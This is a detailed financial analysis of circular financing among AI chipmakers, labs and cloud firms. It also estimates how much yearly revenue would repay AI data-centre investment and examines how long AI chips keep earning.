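AMD, Nvidia's main rival, offered a customer its own shares instead of buying the customer's. In October 2025 it issued OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, according to AMD's filing. OpenAI earns the first portion of the shares after AMD delivers one gigawatt of chips, and the rest as its purchases rise to six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach certain targets, according to OpenAI's announcement. MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10%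 Stake* gives one target as $600, compared with a price of $164.67 just before the deal. The full warrant would be worth about $26 billion at the earlier price and $96 billion at $600. Deliveries were due to start in the second half of 2026, so OpenAI has probably earned few, if any, of the shares.

A warrant of this kind is effectively a discount, so American accounting rules require AMD to subtract the warrant's original value from its revenue as OpenAI earns the shares. Nvidia makes no such deduction when it buys OpenAI shares at a fair price. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost of the discount because the new shares reduce their portion of the company. AMD has since given Meta a warrant for another 160 million shares, according to a filing published by Boardroom Alpha. If both customers earn all their shares, the existing shareholders' portion will shrink by about a sixth.

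The cloud company Akamai copied the idea in September 2026. According to Lee, Anthropic agreed to buy $11.6 billion of Akamai's services over seven years and received a warrant for about 5% of Akamai's shares. About 2% came with the contract, and Anthropic earns roughly another 1% for each further $3 billion it spends.

Oracle's contract to sell OpenAI $300 billion of computing power over about five years becomes part of a loop when OpenAI pays with money from Nvidia and Oracle buys Nvidia's chips. Maps of circular deals often include the contract, but it isn't circular on its own, because Oracle is selling a service and OpenAI has to find the money to pay for it. The contract was still in force in July, when S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. Lee reports that OpenAI then accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of signed orders.

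Oracle must build the data centres before it earns most of that money. S&P expected it to spend about $42 billion more than it took in during its current financial year. The contract averages $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion in late September. OpenAI therefore needs much more revenue or new investors to pay Oracle and everyone else. If OpenAI can't pay, Oracle will be left with leases it can't cancel.

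Amazon, Google and Microsoft each own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, called such deals "typically poorly disclosed" in its June annual report, according to Fortune (2026).

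Anthropic's customers were soon paying it more than that $15 billion in a single quarter. *Is there an AI bubble?*, an online map of the deals (Francis, 2026), puts its revenue in the latest quarter at $17 billion. But it also counts $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases in Anthropic's amended flotation filing. About half of that is due before the end of 2030, which works out at roughly $110 billion a year, against annualised revenue of $68 billion. Anthropic may now rely less on its suppliers' investments, but those suppliers depend heavily on its growth.

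### What the BIS counted

BIS economists made the first broad count of these links in *Circular relationships among AI firms* (bulletin no. 137, 1 October). Their sample covers 1,246 AI firms and 972 investment ties from 2021 to 2025. For each tie, they checked whether the investor and the firm it invested in also had a supply relationship.

Lee reports that 55.2% of the investment in AI firms came from other AI firms, while 28.7% of what AI firms invested went to other AI firms. When one AI firm invested in another, the two also had a supply relationship in 16.1% of cases, but those cases accounted for 46.4% of the money. The average investment between firms with a supply relationship was therefore about four and a half times as large as between firms without one.

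The 55.2% figure measures investment, so it does not show that more than half of AI revenue is circular, as people sometimes imply. It also includes investors that sell nothing to the firms they fund. If it is a share of the money rather than of the number of deals, about a quarter of investment in AI firms (55.2% of 46.4%) came from a trading partner. Firms may have spent some of that money on staff or on another supplier's chips. But the data may understate circular funding, because they stop before the largest deals of 2026 and a count of investments leaves out guarantees.

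Circular revenue probably matters most at Nvidia, and the company's accounts allow a rough estimate of it. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, an average of $19.4 billion a quarter (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the latest quarter, so if every invested dollar had come back as an order, about a sixth of that revenue would have been Nvidia's own money.

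Nvidia doesn't publish its sales to customers that it finances, but a sixth is a reasonable middle guess for the share of its revenue that comes from money it supplied. Most of its revenue would then come from other sources. The true share could be lower, because Nvidia also invests in companies that don't buy its chips. It could also be higher, because if Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, banks may lend the lab another $20 billion, and the lab can spend all $30 billion on chips.

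### The telecom lenders of 2000

The BIS economists compare these deals with the telecom boom of the late 1990s. New telephone and internet companies wanted to build networks but had little cash, so equipment makers lent them the money to buy equipment. By September 2000, the American company Lucent had promised its customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, more than a quarter of its sales that year. Canada's Nortel had promised about $3 billion and Cisco over $2 billion.

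When investors stopped funding the new companies, dozens of them went bankrupt. Lucent charged roughly $3.5 billion against bad customer debts in its 2001 and 2002 financial years. Cisco wrote off hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). The collapse in orders hurt far more than the bad loans. Lucent's yearly sales fell from about $29 billion to $12 billion in two years, partly because some of its best customers had been buying with money Lucent lent them.

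One of them was Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to offices. Lucent had lent Winstar about $700 million by the time Winstar failed in April 2001. In 2009 an American appeals court upheld a finding that Lucent had treated Winstar as a captive buyer and pressed it to order equipment long before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report the sales.

Nvidia has promised more than Lucent did, even in proportion to its size. Osmonbekov reports $118 billion of guarantees and $32 billion of future commitments to neoclouds, which together equal about a third of Nvidia's annualised revenue. The Ohio guarantee, however, covers only the shortfall that remains after a building has been re-let or sold. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, calls Nvidia "double exposed" because a slump would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its stakes. Lucent's history suggests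 that lost sales would be the greater danger.

### Are the orders real?

Defenders of the deals reply that today's suppliers are rich and their customers really want the chips. UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?*, published in October 2025, pointed out that Nvidia would pay OpenAI only as new capacity opened, whereas telecom companies had made fixed and often speculative commitments. It also expected the four biggest technology companies to have $203 billion of free cash flow in 2025. The argument that the companies have plenty of cash no longer holds for the hyperscalers, whose combined free cash flow has since turned negative. It still holds for Nvidia, which could have covered losses with the $61.2 billion it spent on its own shares in the same nine months.

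The shortage of chips is a better argument. When a chipmaker can't meet demand, another buyer takes the chips that a departing customer would have bought. Nvidia's money then affects who gets the chips more than how many it sells. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told analysts that suppliers were "working feverishly to build more", and Nvidia is offering those suppliers capital too.

Tunguz (2026), who invests in start-ups, offers a plausible explanation for why Nvidia would finance its customers if it can sell everything anyway. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, Tunguz believes that Nvidia is helping the customers least likely to become competitors. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data centre products in the latest quarter, but they are designing their own chips to replace them. Neoclouds and labs bought $47.5 billion and need Nvidia's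 financial support.

His figures also offer a small test of whether these customers' demand depends on Nvidia's support. When Nvidia tightened its financing terms, their share of its data centre sales slipped from 45.3% to 44.1%, but their purchases rose by at least 9% in dollars, since Nvidia's total revenue in the previous quarter was only $96.2 billion. If the purchases had depended entirely on Nvidia's support, they should have fallen. One quarter proves little, though, because customers may have arranged the money months earlier.

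A shortage of chips also doesn't prove that end customers want enough AI. *The AI investment race*, a July BIS working paper by Rungcharoenkitkul, models companies that compete for a few dominant positions and invest too much because each wants to get ahead. In the model, committing early through debt and circular financing makes a bust more likely. Such a race could keep every chip factory at full capacity while the labs' customers paid for only part of the computing. *Who's paying whom?* (2026), written by academics for CNA, likewise finds it unclear how much of the boom comes from end users.

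### Which deals hide missing demand?

Nvidia's purchase of OpenAI shares probably affected the timing of its chip sales more than the total. OpenAI has paying customers and other investors, so without Nvidia's money it could have bought many of the same chips later, or sooner with someone else's money. If OpenAI needed a new investment from Nvidia each year to keep ordering, that would be a sign of a lack of demand. AMD's warrants distort its reported sales less, because OpenAI and Meta must take delivery of chips before they earn any shares, and AMD deducts the warrants' cost from its revenue. But the warrants make it harder to tell how much customers would pay for AMD's chips without free shares.

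Guarantees are more worrying. Lenders would normally refuse to finance a campus for a tenant that might not be able to pay, or would charge much more. Nvidia's guarantee removes their reason to do either, and Nvidia pays no cash unless the tenant fails. The Ohio campus could therefore open, fill with Nvidia's chips and add to Nvidia's revenue for years before anyone learned that OpenAI's customers weren't paying enough to cover the rent.

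The most direct way to hide missing demand is for a supplier to buy what customers don't. In September 2025 Nvidia promised to buy, until 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave, a large neocloud, could not sell to others. The agreement was initially worth $6.3 billion. It helps CoreWeave borrow, but if capacity goes unsold, Nvidia pays to use chips it has already sold, and CoreWeave reports the payment as revenue. Nvidia would have made some of its $32 billion of neocloud commitments anyway, because it needs computing for its own research. Even the full $32 billion is small compared with Nvidia's sales, so this kind of hidden shortfall is a minor part of AI revenue so far.

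## How much revenue would repay the investment?

AI companies that finance one another can delay when outside customers have to cover the cost of a data centre, but this doesn't reduce the cost. How much customers must pay each year depends on how much the companies invest, how long the equipment lasts, what return investors want and how much of each dollar of revenue is left after running costs.

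### The repayment formula

A mortgage borrower makes equal payments that cover the interest on the remaining debt and gradually clear the loan. The cash from a data centre has to do the same for its investors. The payment needed each year is:

A = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

K is the sum invested, and r is the yearly return investors require, written as a decimal (0.10 for 10%). n is the number of years the asset earns money, and A is the cash it must bring in each year after running costs.

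The formula follows from the fact that money is worth less the later it arrives. To an investor who requires 10%, $110 next year is worth $100 today, so a payment of A due next year is worth A / (1 + r) today, and one due the year after is worth A / (1 + r)². The investor breaks even if all the payments together are worth K:

K = A / (1 + r) + A / (1 + r)² + … + A / (1 + r)ⁿ

Multiplying both sides by (1 + r) discounts each payment by one year less. Subtracting the original equation then leaves only the first term of the new right-hand side and the last term of the old one, so K × r = A × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ). Dividing both sides by 1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ gives the formula for A.

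If $100 is invested at 10% and repaid in two equal annual payments, the annual payment A is $57.62. After one year the project owes its investor $110, pays $57.62 and still owes $52.38. By the end of the second year that balance has grown to $57.62, and the second payment clears it.

Investors can lend to the American government with almost no risk of default, so they need a higher return, r, from a data centre. Suppose government bonds pay 5% and a data centre has a 1-in-20 chance each year of becoming worthless. Someone who invests $100 in the data centre needs about $110.50 back after a year to match the bonds, because a 95% chance of $110.50 averages about $105. That 10.5% return only makes up for the average loss. Most investors want a higher return still for the uncertainty, particularly because a fall in demand for AI would hurt many data centres at once.

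Published estimates mostly use a return of 10% or 12%. The consultancy CRA (2025) put hyperscalers' current return on equity at about 30%, and reasoned that they would expect at least as much from a new data centre. Managers may hope for that much, but it is too strict a test of whether the investment pays, because shareholders gain from any project that earns more than its cost of capital, even if it earns less than the company's best existing business.

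### What $1,000 billion of spending needs

TrendForce forecasts that nine large cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper, so $1,000 billion is a realistic round figure for one year. Suppose 60% goes on chips and other computing equipment that last five years, 40% goes on buildings and power equipment that last 20, and investors want a 10% return.

The chips must then bring in $600 billion × 0.2638, or about $158 billion a year. The buildings and power equipment must bring in $400 billion × 0.1175, or about $47 billion a year. The total is about $205 billion of cash a year. If half of revenue is left after running costs, customers must pay about $411 billion a year. Chips make up 60% of the investment but 77% of the yearly cash needed, because their cost must be recovered over fewer years.

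The split and the margin are only illustrative. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes about two-thirds of the cost of a campus to computing equipment, which would raise the revenue needed to $430 billion. The margin is harder to estimate. A company that only rents out machines may keep well over half of its revenue after paying for electricity, staff and repairs. But the customer's payment usually also has to cover the wages of researchers at an AI lab and of programmers and sales staff at an application seller, so less of it reaches the owner of the data centre.

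| Change to the example | Cash needed each year | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 205 | 411 |
| Chips last 3 years | 288 | 577 |
| Chips last 7 years | 170 | 340 |
| Investors want 6% | 177 | 355 |
| Investors want 30% | 367 | 734 |
| A third of revenue is left after running costs | 205 | 616 |
| Revenue starts a year late | 226 | 452 |

*Billions of dollars, for $1,000 billion of spending.*

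Chip life and the margin matter more than small differences in the required return. Cutting the return from 10% to 6% saves customers $56 billion a year, while shortening chip life by two years costs them $166 billion. How long today's chips will earn revenue is still disputed.

Assuming equal payments also understates how much owners need to earn in the early years, because they can usually charge less for old chips than for new ones. If the chips brought in 20% less cash each year, they would have to generate about $226 billion in their first year instead of $158 billion, and about $93 billion in their fifth.

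### How the yearly bills add up

The $411 billion a year repays only one year's spending. If the companies spend another $1,000 billion the following year, they need another $411 billion a year, because four years of payments remain on the first chips. After five such years, customers must pay about $2.05 trillion a year.

From then on, each new year of spending still adds $411 billion to the revenue needed, but the oldest chips wear out, which removes $317 billion. The total therefore rises by only $94 billion a year as buildings accumulate, and levels off at about $3.5 trillion after 20 years.

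Actual spending has been growing quickly rather than holding steady. On Vanguard's figures and the example's assumptions, the hyperscalers would need about $940 billion a year from customers by 2028 to repay their spending from 2025 to 2027 alone, with nearly half of that going towards 2027's spending. Comparing this year's revenue with this year's capex is of little use by itself, because much of the equipment has not started to generate revenue and customers will have several years to pay for it. Because of this delay, revenue can look adequate for the data centres already open but be far too low to pay for what the companies have ordered.

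### Why the published estimates disagree

Estimates of the revenue needed to repay the investment in AI range from $650 billion to $6 trillion a year, but some of the best-known estimates aren't yearly figures.

In 2023 David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital noticed a large gap between what companies were spending on AI chips and what AI products were earning. He estimated that repaying the investment would take $200 billion in revenue. By June 2024 the same calculation gave $600 billion, the figure in the title of Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*. He doubled Nvidia's annualised revenue because chips made up about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled the result so that the business using the chips could keep a gross margin of 50%.

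In July, Cahn used the same method to reach $1.5 trillion in *AI's $1.5T Question* (dcahn, 2026). Doubling the $750 billion or so that forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centres in 2026 gives the same answer. This is the revenue needed over the whole life of one year's purchases, not a yearly requirement. Adding up his figures since ChatGPT's launch gives roughly $3 trillion, also a lifetime total. He expects the calculation based on Nvidia's sales to underestimate the required revenue by a growing amount, because Google and others are making more of their own AI chips and memory is taking a larger share of the cost.

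Cahn's method leaves out any return for investors. The 2023 original, Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $200B Question*, acknowledged that it also left out a profit margin for the cloud companies. His answer is still reasonable. With the formula and the example's assumptions, $750 billion of spending needs about $308 billion a year, or $1.54 trillion over five years. Two errors in Cahn's total almost cancel out. It is too low because it includes no return, and too high if customers have only five years to pay, because the buildings will go on earning for another 15.

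JPMorgan's estimate is much lower relative to the amount invested. In November 2025 the bank calculated that earning a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity", according to Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. That would be about $35 a month from every iPhone user. J.P. Morgan Asset Management repeated the figure in January 2026.

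The bank expected a little over $5 trillion of investment, so we can use the formula to see where the $650 billion comes from. If an asset lasts for ever, (1 + r)⁻ⁿ falls to zero and the yearly payment is K × r. On $5 trillion at 10%, that is $500 billion, so investors would receive 77% of revenue and the other $150 billion would have to cover all running costs.

If chips last five years and buildings last 20, the same $5 trillion investment needs $1.03 trillion of cash a year. At a 77% margin, that raises the annual revenue needed from $650 billion to about $1.33 trillion. Lowering the margin to 50% raises it to $2.05 trillion, or about $110 a month from every iPhone user. A little under half of the increase from $650 billion to $2.05 trillion comes from chips wearing out, and the rest comes from running costs. The 77% margin can be defended for a company that only rents out machines, but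 $650 billion a year is enough "into perpetuity" only if somebody else pays for the replacement chips. JPMorgan has since raised its investment estimate from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, according to Fortune (2026), which would raise the $650 billion figure to about $700 billion.

The consultancy Bain based its estimates on how much revenue cloud companies have for each dollar of capex when their spending is sustainable, rather than on a required return and a useful life. It used a ratio of four to one, so in Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), $500 billion of yearly spending needs $2 trillion of yearly revenue. Bain's update in September 2026 kept the ratio but tripled the spending. By 2031, spending of up to $1.5 trillion a year would need $6 trillion of yearly revenue, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031*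 (2026).

A four-to-one ratio of revenue to capex suits a mature industry better than a young one. In the $1,000 billion example, yearly revenue has to be about twice yearly capex after five years of steady spending, and three and a half times after 20 years. Hyperscalers' capex has risen fivefold since 2023, so they have few old data centres whose costs they still need to recover. Bain's estimate is more useful for judging when AI companies could pay for construction from their sales, as established cloud companies have done, without relying on lenders.

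In 2025, Bain estimated that revenue would still fall $800 billion a year short even if companies moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud and spent all their savings from AI on it as well. The uses of AI that Bain can identify now would bring in $1.2–1.8 trillion a year by 2031, according to *You Won't Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In* (McGeever, 2026). At least $4.2 trillion would have to come from new products such as robots and self-driving vehicles. If the four-to-one ratio overstates the revenue needed, it overstates this gap too.

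### The newest estimates

Several calculations from 2026 do allow for assets wearing out. The Australian share-trading service nabtrade (2026) starts from Goldman Sachs's estimate that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta will invest $5.3 trillion between 2025 and 2030. It assumes an average asset life of eight years, a 12% return and a cash margin of 40%. With those inputs, the formula gives required revenue of about $2.7 trillion a year.

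Van Nieuwerburgh's model is the most detailed. Its October version projects nearly $9 trillion of American investment from 2025 to 2032, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). The September version projected $10.3 trillion, but the new one leaves out projects that would open later and allows for cancellations. Once the data centres are running normally, they need $3.55 trillion of revenue a year to earn 10% before any borrowing, assuming equipment lasts six years and half of revenue is left after running costs. They need $5.38 trillion if only a third is left, or $5.7 trillion if equipment lasts three years.

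The simple formula comes close to these results. With $6 trillion in equipment that lasts six years and $3 trillion in buildings that last 20, it gives about $3.5 trillion, or $5.5 trillion if the equipment lasts only three years. The match is partly luck, since some of the equipment bought in 2025 will have worn out by 2032. But it suggests that the answer depends far more on the formula's assumptions than on the model's finer details.

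Gartner, a research and advisory firm, calculates that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue in total by the end of 2030 to earn 12% on $7.5 trillion of worldwide AI investment since 2025 (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). It expects them to receive no more than $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of at least $4.9 trillion.

That deadline is harsh, because a data centre that opens in 2030 will have nearly all its working life ahead of it. Suppose instead that spending rises steadily to almost $2 trillion in 2030, as Gartner expects, and that each year's spending earns a 12% return over the asset lives used in the example, starting the following year. By the end of 2030 the owners should have collected about $3.2 trillion in cash. That would take a little under $5 trillion of revenue if they kept two-thirds of it as cash, and a little over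 $6 trillion if they kept half. They would still fall short, but by less, roughly $1–3 trillion.

Gartner also assumes that no more than 30% of revenue from AI software, services and consumer products, which it expects to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, will go towards infrastructure. If data centre owners keep two-thirds of that 30%, only a fifth of what customers pay is left to repay investors. The $1,000 billion example would then need about $1 trillion a year from customers instead of $411 billion. But Gartner defines AI revenue broadly, probably including consulting and software that use little computing. The 50% margin may be too high for all of that revenue, though it is more plausible for money spent directly on AI models.

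The table's last column makes the estimates comparable by assuming a 10% return, a 50% margin, and the example's split and asset lives for each investment figure.

| Estimate | Investment | Revenue needed, by its own method | Revenue needed, by the example's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, July 2026 | $750 billion in one year | $1.5 trillion over its lifetime | $0.3 trillion a year |
| JPMorgan, November 2025 (Tom's Hardware) | Just over $5 trillion | $0.65 trillion a year | $2.1 trillion a year |
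| Bain, 2025 | $0.5 trillion a year | $2 trillion a year | $1.0 trillion a year after five years |
| Bain, September 2026 (The National) | Up to $1.5 trillion a year | $6 trillion a year | $3.1 trillion a year after five years |
| nabtrade, August 2026 | $5.3 trillion | $2.7 trillion a year | $2.2 trillion a year |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | Nearly $9 trillion | $3.55 trillion a year | $3.7 trillion a year |
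| Gartner, October 2026 (Hong) | $7.5 trillion | $8.5 trillion in total by 2030 | $3.1 trillion a year |

The four estimates that start from a total of $5 trillion or more now fall between $2.1 trillion and $3.7 trillion a year. Most of the remaining difference comes from what each total covers. Goldman's covers four companies, Gartner's covers the world, and Van Nieuwerburgh's covers only the United States but runs for two more years. The last column assumes all of each investment is in use at once, so its figures are somewhat too high for the longer periods.

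The investment total is uncertain. Recent market commentary puts it at $4–8 trillion over the next five years, according to Goldman Sachs, and repaying that would take $1.6–3.3 trillion a year in revenue from customers. Goldman's own estimate was $4.5 trillion before the companies reported their results for the first quarter of 2026, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. It then rose to $5.3 trillion, which added about $330 billion to the revenue needed each year.

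### Do AI customers have to repay all of it?

Hyperscalers also build data centres for websites, databases and other ordinary cloud work, which AI customers shouldn't be expected to pay for. McKinsey, another consultancy, expects AI to account for about 70% of demand for data centres by 2030. If 70% of the $1,000 billion is for AI, AI customers need to pay $287 billion a year instead of $411 billion. AI's share of the cost is probably higher than its share of demand, though, because AI equipment is so expensive.

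Ordinary cloud customers have to pay for the other $123 billion. Analysts can include both this capex and the revenue from it, or leave out both. Comparing all capex with AI revenue alone makes the gap too large, and comparing only AI capex with all cloud revenue makes it too small. AI and ordinary cloud revenue can't be cleanly separated, because some ordinary revenue is a return on AI. Managers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft told investors that customers who run AI also buy more of their ordinary services, according to S&P Global (2026).

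Defenders of the spending also argue that the largest companies can earn a return without selling any AI. The investment firm Activant Capital points to Google and Meta, which have used AI to find extra revenue in businesses that already took in over $100 billion. AI can also earn a return by preventing a loss. Suppose a search engine generates $100 billion a year in cash after running costs, but would generate only $80 billion if rivals offered better AI answers. Spending on AI to keep up with them then preserves $20 billion a year, even though reported profit doesn't rise. That does as much to repay investors as $40 billion of new revenue at a 50% margin.

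This argument is sound for Google but hard to apply to the whole industry. If Google and Meta both spend heavily to win the same advertisers, part of the profit one protects is profit the other fails to gain. Labs and neoclouds have no existing profits to protect. Shareholders may be disappointed because they paid for the $100 billion when they bought their shares and probably assumed it would continue. Even if the spending was the right decision, a company that has to spend hundreds of billions to keep its existing profits is worth less than one that doesn't.

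Finally, AI labs use much of their computing power to train new models, and they could cut this spending once their models are good enough. CRA notes that the cost of serving each extra customer may drop sharply after training, which would raise returns. In the example, raising the margin from 50% to 60% would reduce the required revenue from $411 billion to $342 billion a year.

Less training would reduce what the industry has to buy in future, but not the cost of chips already installed. If a third of those chips had been training models, their owners would have to sell 50% more AI than before to put them all to paid use, which could force prices down. A lab that stopped training would also have to trust its competitors to stop, because customers can switch to whichever company trains a better model. The saving is most likely if progress slows for everyone, but then customers may have less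 reason to spend more.

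## How long do the chips keep earning?

A chip's physical life ends when it breaks down. Its accounting life is the useful life that managers forecast in the owner's books when they buy it. Its economic life lasts as long as the owner makes more money by running the chip than by switching it off or replacing it. Nobody knows in advance how long the economic life will be, but investors can recover their money only during that time, so customers have to pay more each year if it is short.

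Breakdowns are probably the smallest worry. Customers are still renting Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, an unnamed Google architect had put the service life of AI chips in data centres at only one to three years in 2024.

### When to remove a chip that still works

Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, draws up to 700 watts. Even if the rest of the server and the cooling double that, the electricity costs about 11 cents an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The chip rented for $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, according to figures from the computing marketplace Ornn reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). At that price, the electricity bill alone is no reason to switch it off.

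The larger cost of keeping an H100 running is that it uses power that could supply a newer chip. Nvidia's B200 draws about 1,000 watts and rented for $6.75 an hour. Counting only the power the chips themselves use, H100s brought in $4.69 an hour per kilowatt and B200s brought in $6.75. An owner with no spare power could earn 44% more by switching to B200s, but would have to buy them first.

Suppose a B200 and its share of a server cost $50,000. To recover that and earn 10% a year over five years, the owner needs about $13,200 a year. The extra $2.06 an hour comes to about $13,500 a year if customers rent the chip three-quarters of the time, so replacing the H100s barely pays and the owner keeps them. If a later chip at the same price earned three times as much per kilowatt as the H100, the extra income would be over $60,000 a year. The owner would then replace the H100s even if they all still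 worked.

Fortune (2026) quotes a stricter definition from the investor Chris Brightman, who considers an asset obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital. That is the right test before buying a chip. After the purchase, the money is already spent, so it makes sense to keep running a chip that covers only its running costs if there is nothing better to replace it with. A chip can therefore be fully used and still be a bad investment.

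### What the companies assume

The table draws on Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), Microsoft (2026) and Hudson Labs' extracts from Meta's annual reports. CoreWeave's figure comes from its 2025 flotation documents.

| Company | Life of servers and network equipment | Changes since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | Servers from 4 to 6 years in 2023 |
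| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | From 5 to 6 years in 2024, then back to 5 for some equipment in 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | From 4–5 to 5.5 years in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | None |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | – |

Microsoft had already extended the useful life of its servers from four years to six in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. Alphabet changed its server lives six months later, which cut its 2023 depreciation by $3.9 billion, according to *The Useful Life Question*. Both companies must have relied mostly on experience with ordinary servers, which is weak evidence about AI chips. Alphabet (2026) listed no change to server lives in its report for the first half of 2026.

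In January 2025, Amazon shortened the period over which it depreciates some equipment, citing the faster pace of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence". Meta lengthened its depreciation period the same month, which reduced its depreciation for the year by about $2.9 billion. It has since extended the period to seven years for some servers that don't run AI, according to CTech.

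To see how these choices affect the accounts, suppose a company buys $12 billion of chips that bring in $3.5 billion of cash a year, after running costs, for six years.

| | 6-year life | 4-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation each year, years 1–4 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Profit each year, years 1–4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Profit each year, years 5–6 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Total profit | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Cash received minus purchase price | 9.0 | 9.0 |

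*Billions of dollars, before interest and tax.*

The shorter life cuts profit by two-thirds in the early years and raises it later. The choice doesn't change cash flow in any year, because the company pays $12 billion at the start and collects $3.5 billion a year either way. American tax law sets its own depreciation schedules, so the tax bill doesn't change either.

The choice matters to investors when the forecast is wrong. If the chips stop earning after four years, they have brought in only $2 billion more than they cost. A company that assumed they would last six years will have reported $6 billion of profit by then, and must write off the $4 billion of chips still on its books.

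### Burry's charge

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, attacked these estimates in November 2025, calling the stretching of asset lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Nvidia releases a new chip design roughly every year. Burry estimated that the large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

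Spending has grown so much since then that his figure no longer looks extreme. Depreciating computing equipment bought since the start of 2025 over four years instead of six would add about $195 billion of depreciation over the same three years, and a three-year life would add about $390 billion. These estimates assume that 60% of the capex in Vanguard's figures goes on chips and other computing equipment, and that depreciation starts the year after purchase. Microsoft alone made a net profit of $134 billion in the year to June 2026, so even the larger sum, spread over several companies and three years, would reduce their profits without wiping them out.

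Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, rejects the accusation of fraud. Accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can honestly choose different lives for the same chip. For example, Amazon rents computing to customers who may want the newest chips, while Meta mostly uses its chips for its own advertising and recommendations. Cooper adds that managers have a reason to be realistic because they later have to explain any losses on equipment they retire early. Amazon took a charge of about $920 million for such retirements when it shortened its estimates of useful life.

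That incentive is weaker while spending is growing. If the company in the example bought $12 billion of chips every year, the longer life would raise its profit by $1 billion in the first year and $4 billion in the fourth, but would have no effect from the sixth year on. If it bought more chips each year, the benefit would continue, because depreciation would stay below spending on new chips. The managers who chose the longer life could have left by the time the benefit ended.

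Cooper concedes that early depreciation may also be too low because American rules, unlike international ones, don't require a company to depreciate each major part of an asset separately. If $60 of a $100 installation lasts four years and $40 lasts twelve, separate depreciation would be $18.30 a year at first, but a single average life of 7.2 years gives only $13.90.

Nvidia and its customers have replied with examples of old chips that are still in heavy use. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that A100s sold six years earlier were fully used, although the A100 had been on sale for little more than five years. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that when the contract for a batch of H100s ended, the company immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software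 keeps old hardware productive for longer.

In August CoreWeave announced a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. The contract is stronger evidence that old chips will keep earning than their being in use today, because the customer has committed to future payments. But CoreWeave may have bought these chips well after 2020, so the contract doesn't show that any single chip will earn for nine years. CoreWeave hasn't said how much the customer will pay. It also borrows against its chips, so it benefits if lenders believe they last.

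These replies combine two claims that Rajgopal (2026), an accounting professor at Columbia University, separates in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* He points out that a working chip proves neither that the company spread its cost over time correctly nor that the purchase earned enough. He wants companies to publish enough about their chips for outsiders to test each claim. The companies disclose the useful lives they assume, which makes an accusation of fraud hard to sustain. But the oldest large AI installations are only now reaching five or six years, and so far a five-year life is easier to defend than a six-year one.

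### What older chips rent for

Rental prices offer a check that doesn't depend on a company's accountants. Resale prices would be a more direct check, but Rajgopal warns that few used chips are sold and that their prices swing with shortages and gluts.

During the first shortage, in 2023, some companies asked as much as $8 an hour for an H100. By late 2024 renters could find one for about $2. The price then rose by around 30% between November 2025 and April 2026 as customers who couldn't get newer chips turned to older ones, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. The October figures below come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

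| Date | H100 rent per hour | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Up to $8 | Asking prices |
| Late 2024 | About $2 | Cheaper offers |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn's price |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn's price |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Actual rentals from neoclouds |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Middle of 36 advertised prices |

Rents clearly rose in 2026, but the table can't show whether they fell again after September, because the October figures measure different things. Intrator said in August that older chips were renting for at least as much as they had years before. That can't be true if the comparison is with the highest short-term rents of 2023, so he was presumably thinking of long contracts, which usually cost less per hour.

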